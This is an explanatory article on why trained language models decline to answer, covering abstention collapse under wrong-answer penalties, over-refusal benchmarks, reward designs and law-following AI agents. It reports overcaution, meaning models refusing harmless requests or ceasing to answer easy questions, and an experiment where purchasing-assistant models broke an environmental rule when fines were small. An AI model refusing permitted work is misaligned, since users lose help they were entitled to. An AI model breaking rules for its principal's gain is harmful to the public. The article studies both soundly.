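This is the main identity in the paper, and it contains the same factor *σ*′(*v*) as the reward. Suppose the model originally answered 88% of the time. Once it answers only half the time, the formula gives a pull of about 0.50 back towards its old behaviour. When it answers only once in a thousand times, the pull is about 0.009, which is more than fifty times weaker even though the model has moved much further from where it started.

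The collapse needs three conditions, and removing any one of them prevents it in the class of models that Che and colleagues analysed:

- Answering every question loses points on average, which means that the model's average accuracy is below Chow's threshold.
- The questions share one signal of limited range for deciding whether to answer, so the hard ones drag the easy ones down.
- The model chooses between answering and silence during training.

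The average score is a poor warning sign because it rises steadily towards zero as the model stops answering. In one simulation, a rational decider facing a penalty of 4.5 would have answered 47% of the questions, but the trained model answered none after 10,000 steps. With a penalty of 1, the model kept answering because its average accuracy of 55% was above the 50% threshold.

A rational decider and a trained model can therefore respond differently to the same penalties. The rational decider compares two expected scores for each question separately, whereas the model changes in small steps, each of which depends on all the questions together and on how often the model still answers. If the penalty were lowered, a firm that had refused too much business would approve more immediately, but a model that had stopped answering would barely change, because it would almost never give an answer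 to which the new penalty applied.

A popular training method called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, can also distort the penalty. It compares the responses to a question and divides their scores by how widely they vary. Suppose seven of eight responses are silent and one gives an answer. The answer then counts for +2.65 if right and −2.65 if wrong, whether *λ* is 1 or 9. The size of the penalty cancels out, so the threshold for answering shifts to 50%. With a penalty of 4.5, training would encourage answers with a 50–82% chance of being right, which the penalty was meant to discourage. This happens only once answers have become rare, so the same training run can first make a model withhold too many answers and later reward it for answers that are too risky.

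### The experiment on Qwen2.5

Che and colleagues tested the theory on the open Qwen2.5 models, using short trivia questions and a penalty of 4.5 for wrong answers. They built the training mix to meet the first condition. For 80% of the questions, the smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, was right only 15–35% of the time, and for the other 20% it was right at least 90% of the time. The model's first output had to be one of two symbols, for answering or refusing, so the researchers could read its probability of answering directly.

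They then tracked 500 easy questions that they had kept out of training. In all three runs, the median probability of answering these fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps, and was at most 0.00002 by step 8,000. When the researchers made the model answer, it was right 94–97% of the time. Chow's threshold was 82%, so a rational decider would have answered nearly all of these questions.

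A control experiment shows that the model's silence came from the hard questions' influence on the reward. The researchers removed that influence and left everything else unchanged, including the anchor and the random draws. The median probability of answering the easy questions then stayed at 1.000 at every check in all three runs. At the end of training, the reward's push on the model measured zero in the collapsed model and 108 in the control. The anchor's push on the collapsed model was below 0.000000001.

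The larger model, with 7 billion parameters, was more cautious from the start. Of the questions it could answer, it answered 91% when it had no option to decline, but only 51% when it did. It too collapsed by step 10, and its median probability of answering stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps. It partly recovered between steps 6,310 and 7,943. The median returned to 1.0 but the mean reached only 0.65, so the model was still declining many easy questions. This was a single run, and the smaller model did not recover in 8,000 steps. The theory allows for both outcomes because recovery time is extremely sensitive to the details of the run. A developer with an ordinary training budget might stop long before any recovery.

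### Reporting confidence and setting the threshold later

The repair that Che and colleagues propose is to remove silence from training altogether. The model answers every question and also reports *c*, its confidence of being right. Its score is

*α* × (1 if right, 0 if wrong) + 1 − (*Y* − *c*)²,

where *Y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term, known as the Brier score, is best on average when *c* equals the true chance of being right. The push towards that value is 2(*q* − *c*), with no factor that shrinks as the model becomes more cautious. The user then applies Chow's threshold to the reported confidence and hides any answer below it.

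The score needs both parts. With the Brier part alone, a model that is right 30% of the time and reports this honestly scores 0.79 on average, while one that is right 10% of the time and reports that honestly scores 0.91. The model could improve its score by getting worse at hard questions and reporting its lower accuracy. Setting *α* above 1 removes that incentive.

In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, this training raised the share of questions that passed the threshold from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. In a single run of the larger model, 98% passed and accuracy reached 94%. The confidence figure came from a small component that read the model's internal state. It is not yet known whether a model could learn to state its confidence as reliably in words, since other research suggests that stated confidence tracks how committed a model is to its answer more than whether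 the answer is correct.

Separating the estimate from the decision also makes the penalty easier to change. If the harm from a wrong answer doubled from 4.5 to 9, the user would raise the threshold from 82% to 90% without retraining the model. Similarly, Italian banks grade their suspicious transaction reports from 1 to 5, which lets investigators decide which level of suspicion deserves attention.

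Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, apply a threshold while the model is still reasoning. A small added network estimates the chance that the current line of reasoning will lead to a right answer, and the system stops when that chance falls below the value of abstaining. They prove that with a perfect estimate this is at least as good as never stopping. On a set of olympiad mathematics problems, one model got 43% right when it had to answer every question. When the system withheld 90% of the answers, 91% of the rest were right, compared with 75% for the best alternative method.

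### Penalties that did not silence the model

Other researchers have trained models with penalties and seen no collapse. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. Other versions penalized or rewarded declining, so the comparison directly tests whether an asymmetry in the scoring carries over to the model's behavior. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, when the model had access to retrieved documents.

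| Score for silence | Threshold under Chow's rule | Right | Wrong | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| −1 | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The model almost never abstained when the penalty for abstaining was as large as the penalty for a wrong answer, and it abstained more often each time the penalty for abstaining was reduced. A general preference for inaction does not easily explain this pattern. The result also supports the argument about tests that reward guessing, because the model had seldom abstained before and stopped doing so when the scoring made no allowance for uncertainty.

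The model's choices resemble Chow's rule in detail, though not at every step. When the score for silence rises from 0 to +0.5, a rational decider should stop giving answers that have a 50–75% chance of being right. The model's right answers fell by 6.1 percentage points and its wrong ones by 3.6, so about 63% of the answers it withdrew were right. The step from −1 to −0.5 also fits, with 17% of the withdrawn answers right and a predicted range of 0–25%. The step from −0.5 to 0 does not fit, because only 13% were right and the predicted range was 25–50%. Each row comes from a separately trained model, so some mismatch is to be expected.

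Scoring silence at 0 looks best in the paper's comparison, but the paper measures truthfulness as the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. The training score follows the same rule, so a model trained on it has an advantage in the comparison.

The models left far more questions unanswered when they had no documents to consult. Qwen2.5 7B gave no answer to 91% of the questions in MuSiQue, a set that requires several steps of reasoning, and the share it answered correctly fell from 7.9% to 3.6%. Only about 40% of the answers it still gave were right, so with a threshold of 50%, answering even fewer questions would have improved its score.

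R-Tuning, a method without a penalty for wrong answers, produced a clearer case of a model declining needlessly. It trains a model to copy the response "I don't know" for questions the model got wrong in every one of many attempts. Wei and colleagues tested a model trained this way on school mathematics problems, which were not part of its training. It declined 91% of them and got 2% right, although the original model got 83% right. Some of this drop in accuracy may be a real loss of skill, because ordinary fine-tuning on the same material cut accuracy to 16%. The model trained with a penalty got 85% right and declined only 3%.

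*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) varies the reward for silence from question to question. If the model gets a question right in six of its eight attempts, training lowers the reward for silence, and if it gets most attempts wrong, training raises it. A flat penalty for refusing would also punish justified refusals, which this method avoids. The trainer can do this only because the model's other attempts show what it would have answered. The gain over a fixed reward was small, with better abstention on 17 of 31 question sets, and the results come from one training run per model.

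Che and colleagues offer three reasons why these two projects saw no collapse. Both used a penalty of 1, and GRPO's cancellation has no effect at that value. Their training questions may have been easy enough, especially with documents to consult, that answering everything did not lose points. A rising average score would also have hidden any partial collapse.

The second reason fits the results with documents, where Llama could reach 60% accuracy by always answering. It fits less well without documents, where Llama's accuracy on CRAG was about 40%, below the threshold, yet the trained model still attempted 55% of the questions. The difference may lie in how the models declined, since a refusal in the Qwen2.5 experiment was a single forced symbol at the start, while these models could reason before saying that they didn't know. Che and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested refusals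 in free text.

A higher penalty does not always cause a collapse either. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B with thresholds of 60–90%, well above its accuracy on the trivia questions they used. Before training, it answered 79% of the questions and got 43% of its answers wrong. After training, four versions answered 28–46% and got 22–31% of their answers wrong. Training made the model much more cautious, but only one version scored better than it would have by never answering. On a harder set of questions, all four scored worse than they would have by never answering, so they were still answering too often.

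They also trained a separate component to rate the original model's answers and show only those above the threshold. It showed 31% of the answers to the trivia questions, and 14.5% of those shown were wrong. It did better than any of the models trained with penalties, but on the harder set it too scored lower than answering no questions at all.

In other work, however, models have learned to refuse almost every question. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) describes AI agents that search for information before they answer. When researchers trained these agents from scratch with a fixed reward of just 0.05 for refusing, the agents refused 99.9% of the time. If a wrong answer earned nothing and a right one earned 1, a rational agent would refuse only when its chance of being right was below 5%. An agent that hasn't yet learned to search may well be below 5%, and once it always refuses, it has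 no way to learn. By contrast, *Abstain-R1* (2026) reports a small model that learned to decline unanswerable questions and explain what was missing while still doing well on answerable ones.

### Stating the penalty in the question

The proposal to print the threshold in each question depends on models acting on it, and Terven and colleagues found that they did so only slightly. Raising the stated threshold from 65% to 85% reduced the share of trivia questions answered by about 2 percentage points, both in the model trained with a penalty that varied with the stated threshold and in one trained with a fixed penalty. The training had made both models more cautious but not very sensitive to the stakes.

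Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, told models the payoffs for their answers without training them, and cited deterrence theory as one reason to expect this to work. With no special instructions, GPT-5 mini answered 97% of a set of obscure factual questions. When the researchers told it to say "I don't know" if uncertain, but mentioned no penalty, it answered 29% and withheld more than half of the answers it would have got right. Under the same instruction, the older Llama 3 8B answered 0.2%.

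They then told the model it would score +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for abstaining, asked it for a confidence estimate and added some principles about truthfulness. GPT-5 mini answered 56% of the questions and kept 81% of its right answers. Under these payoffs, answering scores better on average than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 70%, so a model that judged its chances correctly would get less than 30% of its answers wrong. GPT-5 mini got 36% wrong. Selecting the same number of answers by the model's stated confidence reduced this to 32%.

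### How far the results reach

The researchers observed the collapse on short factual questions in one family of models, and they chose the mix of questions to produce it. The models are far smaller than the leading ones of late 2026. Grading errors are unlikely to explain the collapse. The researchers checked 3,600 graded answers by hand and found that the automatic grader had rejected some right ones, but correcting for this left the average accuracy at about 46%, well below the threshold of 82%.

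None of these experiments involved a legal task. A trivia question has an answer key, so a grader can penalize every mistake, but legal violations often go undetected, and lawyers may disagree about whether one occurred. The models in these experiments also declined to answer because they were unsure of a fact, whereas a model that refuses on safety grounds may know the answer.

The first condition for a collapse gives a rough idea of when legal training might be at risk. If 95% of the transactions a model reviews are lawful, approving everything loses points on average only when the penalty is more than 19 times the reward. The fine in the first example was 100 times the firm's gain, so a model trained on that firm's payoffs would meet the condition, even though approving would almost always be right.

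## Safety training and the refusal of harmless requests

Chatbots decline questions they are unsure about, but they also refuse some that they could easily answer, because the request looks dangerous. Developers train them to refuse help with weapons, fraud or abuse, and the models also refuse some harmless requests, such as a question about how to "kill" a frozen computer program. Researchers call this over-refusal.

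The developer is in much the same position as the firm in the first example. If a chatbot gives usable instructions for a weapon, there is a record of the conversation, and the developer may face bad press or a lawsuit. If it refuses a harmless question, the user has to reword it or look elsewhere, and the developer perhaps loses a little goodwill. Training passes this asymmetry on to the model. If it penalizes harmful answers but never needless refusals, refusing is always the safest output.

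Developers have more reason than banks to worry about false alarms. Users can switch to a competitor, and anyone can repeat a refused question, show that it was harmless and publish the result.

### Early counts of needless refusals

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tested language models on 250 harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, such as where to buy a can of coke, and on 200 harmful questions for comparison. Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the harmless questions and partly refused another 22%. It fully refused 24 of the 25 that mentioned violence or crime in a safe setting, such as how to build a weapon in the video game Minecraft. GPT-4 fully refused only 6%, mostly questions about the private details of fictional characters. A small model from Mistral refused almost none, but it complied with even the most harmful requests.

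Each company corrected the error that outsiders had pointed out. Llama 2 had come with a cautious system prompt, standing instructions that precede every conversation. Meta removed it after criticism from Röttger and colleagues, among others, and without it full refusals of harmless questions fell to 14%. After the researchers told Mistral about its model's harmful answers, the company offered an optional cautious system prompt, which raised full refusals from 1% to 10%.

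Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) built a much larger test, *OR-Bench*, by having a language model rewrite harmful requests as harmless ones. Three other models voted on whether each rewrite was harmless, which left 80,000 prompts. Cui and colleagues then selected about 1,000 hard prompts that several leading models had refused, and tested 32 models. The table shows the share of hard prompts that successive models in four families refused.

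| Family | Earliest | Next | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (March 2023, June 2023, January 2024) | 57.4% | 38.4% | 12.7% |
| Llama 70B (2, 3, 3.1) | 96.0% | 37.7% | 3.0% |
| Claude (2.1, 3 Opus, 3.5 Sonnet) | 99.8% | 91.0% | 43.8% |
| Gemini Pro (1.0, 1.5) | 9.7% | – | 88.0% |

These figures overstate everyday over-refusal, because the hard prompts are ones that models had already refused. On the full set, Claude 2.1 refused 73% and the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 49%. The latest Llama and Claude models may also have an advantage, since their refusals probably weren't used to choose the prompts.

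Some of the improvement came with a loss of safety. The last version of GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 62% of the truly harmful prompts, fewer than its predecessors, while Gemini became safer but more likely to refuse harmless prompts. Across all 32 models, the rank correlation between refusing harmless prompts and refusing harmful ones was 0.89, where 1 would mean that the models ranked in the same order on both. Most developers seemed to be choosing how often their models refused, with little success in making them tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.

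### Training that scores both mistakes

An accident at OpenAI shows what can happen when training barely penalizes needless refusals. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes a model trained on ratings from experienced annotators, who scored four answers to each request from 1 to 7. The first version refused every harmless request in the test set and scored "perfect" on safety. The ratings included too few low-rated refusals of harmless requests, so the model had not learned that a refusal could be wrong. This is close to a direct test of the incentive explanation, though it was a single run and the paper describes it only briefly.

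Researchers repaired the ratings and also tried replacing them with written rules. Another language model checks each answer against simple statements, such as "the response contains an apology" or "the response refuses". The researchers add a weighted sum of the results to an ordinary helpfulness score. In a simplified version of the rules, refusing a harmless request is in the same bottom class as complying with a harmful one.

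| Training | Answers with harmful content | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 6.4% | 1.9% |
| Repaired human ratings | 0.0% | 15.3% |
| Written rules | 2.7% | 3.0% |

The rules removed most of the needless refusals but led to more harmful answers. On 790 real user requests that a filter had flagged as unsafe, the model trained with rules produced harmful content 4.0% of the time, compared with 0.2% for the model trained on human ratings. Whether the trade-off was worthwhile depends on how much harm those answers could do, which the percentages don't measure.

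OpenAI later changed what it rewards. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the method it used for GPT-5. A grader gives each response a helpfulness score *h* and a safety score *s*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is

*r* = *h* × *s*.

A severe violation has *s* = 0 and scores zero, however helpful it is. A safe but useless reply has *h* close to 0, so it also scores close to zero. A refusal can still score well if it includes an explanation and a safe alternative.

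The formula implies an action threshold. Suppose a full answer has *h* = 1, and there is a probability *p* that the grader will treat it as a severe violation. The answer earns 1 − *p* on average. If a safe refusal has a helpfulness of *h*₀, answering is better when

*p* < 1 − *h*₀.

The threshold is 90% for a curt refusal worth 0.1 and 40% for a refusal with useful alternatives worth 0.6. Both are far above the firm's 1%, because the model can lose no more from a violation than the reward it would otherwise have earned. A 40% risk would be much too high for a question about biological weapons, so the method relies on partial answers, which give general information and leave out the dangerous details.

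Yuan and colleagues give the example of a question about the electrical circuit for setting off a firework material. OpenAI's earlier model o3, trained to either comply or refuse, answered a neutrally worded version in full and refused a slightly more suspicious one, although both asked for the same information. GPT-5 declined to give the figures even for the neutral version, but explained why and pointed to safety standards and manufacturers' data. That is safer than o3's full answer, but a licensed technician who needed the figures would still have to get them elsewhere, so fewer flat refusals don't always mean that users get more of what they asked for.

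OpenAI also compared two versions of one model that differed only in safety training, using about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. The version trained with the new reward was safer on ambiguous requests, about as safe on plainly harmless and plainly malicious ones, and more helpful when its response was safe. OpenAI used its own graders, and their helpfulness score gives some credit for a good refusal, so it isn't a direct count of over-refusals.

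Anthropic, which makes Claude, has also published a statement that unhelpful answers have downsides. This commits the company to treating over-refusal as a mistake, but readers can't tell from the statement alone how much weight the company gives it in training.

### Does refusing more make a model safer?

In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The correlation between refusing harmless requests (over-refusal) and complying with harmful ones was −0.032, or practically zero. If caution made models safer, those that refused the most harmless requests should have answered the fewest harmful ones. The paper reports over-refusal rates from 0.26% to 40.70% on OR-Bench prompts, although its full results include a lower rate of 0.04% for Mistral 7B.

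| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered harmfully |
|---|---|---|
| Airavata 7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |

Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1 fit the idea of a trade-off, but the other two models don't. Airavata, an Indian model, often made both mistakes, and Qwen2.5 rarely made either.

The near-zero correlation depends heavily on Airavata, whose over-refusal rate is almost four times the next highest. Among the other 20 models, the correlation is about −0.40. The rank correlation for all 21 models, which limits the influence of extreme values, is about −0.31. Both figures suggest that models that refuse more are somewhat safer, but with so few models, either could be due to chance.

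Measurement error may also hide part of the relationship. Al Hasan and Biswas had two language models judge every response. The judges' figures correlated at 0.99 for over-refusal but only 0.36 for harmful compliance, and such noise pulls any correlation towards zero. The choice of models matters too, since Cui and colleagues included many commercial models and found a much closer link between the two kinds of refusal.

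A model's errors depend on its threshold for refusing and on how well it can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Suppose it gives each request a suspicion score, and the scores follow one bell curve for harmless requests, with an average of 0, and another for harmful requests, with an average of 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. If the model refuses every request that scores above 1, it refuses 16% of harmless requests and answers 16% of harmful ones. If it lowers the threshold to 0, it answers only 2.3% of harmful requests but refuses 50% of harmless ones. A better model, whose scores for harmful requests average 4, can set its threshold at 2 and make each kind of error only 2.3% of the time.

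Making a given model more cautious can make it safer. When Mu and colleagues changed the ratio of harmful to harmless requests in training, they saw a clear trade-off between answering harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. But models also differ in how well they tell the two kinds of request apart, so a high refusal rate is poor evidence that a model is safe.

### Surface wording as a rival explanation

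Under the incentive explanation, models have a low threshold for refusal because training punishes answering harmful requests more than refusing harmless ones. Röttger and colleagues proposed a different cause, lexical overfitting. In their view, models react to words such as "kill" or "coke" regardless of what the sentence means, so they can't reliably tell harmless requests from harmful ones. If they are right, changing the wording of requests should change which ones models refuse, even when the incentives stay the same.

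*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) looks for the source of such reactions in the training data. Harmful requests typically contain harmless material too. For example, someone who asks for help making a fake testimonial video mentions making a video and uses the words "can you help me". A model that learns to refuse the request may also learn to associate those harmless parts with refusal.

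Researchers removed the harmful parts from training requests and rewrote the rest in three steps, each less like the original. They then tested these requests on a Llama 3 model that they had retrained to refuse after its original safety training was removed. When the retraining used only harmful requests, the model refused 100% of the cleaned-up requests and 96% of the loosest rewrites, so wording made almost no difference. When harmless examples carried 80% of the weight in training, it refused 71% of the cleaned-up requests and 45% of the loosest rewrites. Wording affected refusals mainly when training also encouraged answering. However, the loosest rewrites also dropped some of the content, so they don't test wording alone.

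The kind of harmless example mattered more than the number. With about 22,000 general-purpose examples, the retrained Llama model refused 57% of a set of ordinary instructions and 96% of school mathematics problems. With 248 examples made from the cleaned-up requests, it refused 21% of the instructions and 1% of the mathematics problems, but compliance with harmful requests on one benchmark rose from 1.4% to 8.0%. Surface wording can't easily explain the 96% refusal rate, since school mathematics shares little vocabulary with crime, so the model seems to have acquired a general habit of refusing.

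Kim and Kim (2026) test the wording explanation more cleanly in *Refuse without Refusal*. They trained models to copy example responses, with no penalty signal. Every version of the training data paired the same 256 harmful requests with responses that declined to help. In one version, the responses began with a stock refusal and then gave reasons, while in another they gave only the reasons. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 39% of XSTest's harmless questions after training with the stock refusals and 71% after training with the reasons alone. Its compliance stayed at 2% on one set of harmful requests and rose from 2% to 6% on another.

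Kim and Kim think that a fixed opening makes the model more likely to associate a few risky words with a ready-made reply. Even when every set of reasons began with the friendly "Thank you for asking!", the model complied with only 44% of the harmless questions. It complied with 80% when the reasons had no fixed opening and named the specific act and its danger.

A further experiment added the stock refusal only to training responses to requests containing one chosen word. When the word was "shoot", compliance with harmless questions containing "shoot" fell from 88% to 72%, while training on the other words left it at 88–90%. A general tendency to answer "no", like the one researchers found in moral dilemmas, would not produce such a specific effect. The result for "money" is less convincing. Compliance with harmless questions containing "money" fell from 60% to 36% when that was the chosen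 word, but it also fell to 42% when any of the other four words was chosen.

### Why correct examples are not always enough

Models may still refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, even after training on examples that answer such requests helpfully. The lack of a penalty for needless refusals may therefore not be the only cause. In *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied why these refusals may continue.

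They compared gradients, which show how training on an example would change each of the model's parameters. Let *m* measure how strongly the model prefers refusing a harmless lookalike to answering it. A small training step on harmful requests changes *m* by about

*η*(*g*ᵣ − *g*ₐ) · *g*,

where *η* is the size of the step and *g* is the average gradient from the harmful requests. The gradients *g*ᵣ and *g*ₐ are those that would teach the model to refuse the lookalike and to answer it. The dot stands for a product that is larger when two gradients point in more similar directions. In Llama 2 7B, *g* was more similar to *g*ᵣ than to *g*ₐ, so learning to refuse harmful requests also pushed the model towards refusing the lookalikes. Hard questions silenced easy ones in a similar way in the Qwen2.5 experiment.

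Chen and colleagues trained each model on 200 harmful requests, 200 ordinary ones and 100 harmless lookalikes, all with correct responses. Their full method also removed the part of each lookalike's gradient that overlapped with the gradients of harmful requests, and trained the model to keep its internal representations of the two groups apart. The table shows how many of OR-Bench's hard harmless prompts the models answered.

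| Model | Before | Correct examples only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 26.5% | 66.0% | 77.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 20.0% | 59.0% | 73.0% |
| Gemma 7B | 62.3% | 58.1% | 70.1% |

Correct examples alone produced about three quarters of the total improvement in the two Llama models. Some of the lookalikes in training came from OR-Bench itself, but the 7B model also improved from 76% to 92% on a benchmark that supplied no training examples. Most of its over-refusal therefore went away once training treated refusing these requests as wrong, as the incentive explanation predicts. With correct examples alone, Gemma improved on XSTest but did slightly worse on the hard prompts.

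The two explanations are compatible. Feedback on needless refusals strongly affects how often a model refuses, while wording helps determine which harmless requests it refuses. Kim and Kim's experiment showed that wording can also cause over-refusal when no part of the training involves a penalty, so a high over-refusal rate does not by itself show that a developer punished misses too heavily.

### Rewarding the reasoning and the answer separately

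Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) found that this reasoning often only confirms a decision the model has already made, so it may do less than expected to help models recognise harmless requests. Given 1,000 harmful prompts, four open models seldom considered how they might comply, and when they did, their final answers tended to be more harmful.

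Kim and Kumar trained a small model, SEAR-1.5B, with two opposing rewards. For harmful prompts, they rewarded it for exploring harmful ideas in its reasoning, up to a limit, and for giving a safe final answer. They expected that working through the harmful reading of a request would help the model identify when a harmless reading was more plausible. They also scored it for helpfulness on harmless prompts, so that it couldn't succeed by refusing everything.

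When the researchers added the two rewards together and applied the total to the whole response, the reasoning grew more and more harmful and the model became less helpful on harmless prompts. Training became stable when they applied the first reward only to the reasoning and the second only to the answer, and skipped responses whose answers had nothing left to improve.

A single score combines the model's resistance to attacks with its compliance with harmless requests. SEAR-1.5B scored 0.930, while the same model trained with a reward for the answer alone scored 0.892. That comparison model was also rewarded for helpfulness on harmless prompts, so a heavier penalty for over-refusal doesn't explain the gain. It's more likely that SEAR-1.5B was better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

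The combined score is the quadratic mean of the two rates (the square root of the average of their squares), which gives more weight to the higher rate. A model that resisted every attack but refused every harmless request would score 0.71, slightly more than one that resisted 70% of attacks and answered 70% of harmless requests. The two rates are therefore more informative than the combined score.

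SEAR-1.5B was also harder to manipulate. When the researchers replaced the start of its reasoning with harmful text from another model, its answers to one set of harmful prompts had an average safety score of 0.901, compared with 0.869 for the version trained on the answer alone. However, the method produces harmful reasoning by design, which a developer would have to keep from users.

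## Proposals for AI agents that follow the law

A chatbot mostly produces text, but an AI agent can also buy goods, move money and change computer records with little supervision, so it can break the law itself. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers design agents to refuse illegal orders and to avoid illegal means of carrying out lawful ones. If developers do this by penalizing only violations, their agents may also refuse a lot of lawful work.

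### Which laws and which agents

O'Keefe and colleagues contrast law-following agents with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to their users and break the law whenever that serves their users' interests. A henchman obeys many laws, but only to keep its user out of trouble. In one of the article's fictional examples, a president secretly orders a team of military AI agents to assassinate an election rival. A law-following agent would refuse even if nobody could prosecute the president.

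They think the case is strongest for agents that exercise government power, because legal immunities often protect officials from lawsuits. Such an agent would have to reach a minimum score on a test of law-following before a government could use it. They are unsure whether private companies should face similar requirements.

These proposals don't require perfect obedience to every law, which might be too burdensome. They put more weight on the core of criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law (which makes people pay for harm they wrongfully cause) than on the rule against jaywalking.

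An agent often won't know whether an act is legal. If it relied on its own reading of the law, it might act on eccentric conclusions. O'Keefe and colleagues find it more appealing for the agent to predict how a court would rule, ignoring any chance that it could bribe the judge or hide evidence. This approach works less well for rules that seldom reach a court, including many that bind the executive branch.

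A prediction like this gives *p*, the probability of a violation, but not the action threshold. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether an agent may ever do something it predicts may be unlawful, and say only that the answer is probably not "never". The call for papers and participants for the Institute for Law & AI's *Workshop on Law-Following AI 2026* still listed both how to predict violations and how strictly agents should obey the law as research questions.

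The drawbacks of refusing that the article discusses fall mainly on the agent's user and on governments that want to adopt AI quickly. O'Keefe and colleagues hope for a first set of rules that prevents the worst outcomes without stalling experiments.

### How strictly agents should obey

O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, describe a meeting of more than forty scholars in Cambridge in August 2025. One theme was that agents that always obey the law resemble perfect enforcement of it. People often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic rules. Software that checked everyone on the internet for breaches of European data protection law would also enforce some rules more aggressively than legislators intended.

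In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, a survey of research on using law to guide AI systems, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) warn that perfect compliance by machines may be possible but undesirable, because lawmakers wrote most laws for people and expected only partial enforcement. They give the example of a self-driving car that keeps to the speed limit in a medical emergency. They add that rigid obedience can be unjust or harmful, and that the law itself excuses some violations, such as those committed out of necessity.

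Only some of this strictness is overcompliance. A car that keeps to the speed limit on an empty road is doing what the law requires, even if most drivers would go faster, but a car that refuses to speed when the law would excuse it is overcomplying. Raising the action threshold would help with doubtful cases like the second, but an agent that is certain it would be breaking the law needs a different kind of permission.

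*PAVE* (2026) proposes one way to grant that permission in simulated societies of AI agents. A language model rates how legitimate it would be to break a particular rule. If the rating is below a fixed threshold, the agent must comply, whatever the benefit of breaking the rule. If the rating is above the threshold, the agent weighs that benefit against the risk and other considerations.

The workshop's starkest example of harmful caution was an autonomous weapon that wrongly refuses to attack a lawful target and so endangers the soldiers relying on it. A weapon that is too permissive harms civilians. The victims of both errors are easy to identify, unlike the deals an overcautious bank loses. The proceedings include no data on how often either error would happen.

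An overcautious reading of the law could also make every copy of a widely used agent refuse the same lawful request, whereas a cautious bank turns away only its own customers. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that one judge's ruling could change the behaviour of every law-following agent, and suggest that panels of randomly chosen judges decide such cases instead.

### What an agent has to lose

An AI agent has no career, licence or share of the profit. According to the workshop proceedings, agents designed only to do what their users intend would not, by default, fear prison, lawsuits or a damaged reputation as people do. They would have no reason to protect themselves as a compliance officer does.

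This could make an agent less cautious than the employee it replaces. In the first example, a loyal agent that adopted the firm's gains and losses would have the firm's threshold of 1% instead of the employee's zero, still far below society's 20%.

Some models seem to calculate on their company's behalf. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve language models act as a company's purchasing assistant and choose a toner cartridge supplier. They told the models to keep costs down and also mentioned an environmental regulation, varying its wording and penalty. The cheapest supplier charged $2,800, while the cheapest with an environmental certificate charged $5,200 and was slower.

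When the instructions said the regulation required certified suppliers and mentioned no fine, ten models complied every time and the other two at least 83% of the time. When the instructions added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, compliance fell from 100% to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash and to 48% for Gemma 4, though five models still complied every time. Gemini returned to 100% when an audit was likely and the fine was $7,200.

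The action threshold helps explain these results. Breaking the rule saved $2,400, so when the fine was also $2,400, breaking the rule paid off on average unless punishment was certain. When the fine was $7,200, it paid off on average only if the chance of punishment was below a third.

Okamoto and colleagues interpret the drop in compliance as evidence that a stated fine turns a prohibition into a price. They compare it to a study in which parents picked up their children late more often after their daycare introduced a fine for lateness. Another possibility is that a model told nothing about penalties assumes they are serious, and learning that the fine is small and unlikely corrects that assumption.

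One version of the test also shows how models act when they don't know what a law requires. The models learned only that the state had enacted an environmental regulation covering purchases above $1,000. Qwen 3.5 Flash always chose a certified supplier, at an extra cost of at least $2,400, while GLM 4.7 Flash did so 19% of the time. The study counts each choice of a certified supplier as compliance, but it was overcompliance if the regulation didn't require certification.

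### How liability could reach an agent's training

The law can make an agent cautious by punishing the people who build or use it. O'Keefe and colleagues list several possible rules. A company could be liable for releasing an agent that isn't law-following, even if the company was not careless. A developer who recklessly failed to make an agent law-following might owe punitive damages, and the state might impose penalties even when a violation does no harm.

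None of these rules makes a developer liable when its agent refuses lawful work, so a developer would have good reason to penalize violations heavily in training. Its agent could then learn a low action threshold even if it had no information about the developer's liability.

Human raters could have the same effect if they overlook needless refusals, as with the early OpenAI model that refused every harmless test request. Training examples could also have this effect if they show agents refusing suspicious orders but never carrying out lawful ones that look suspicious.

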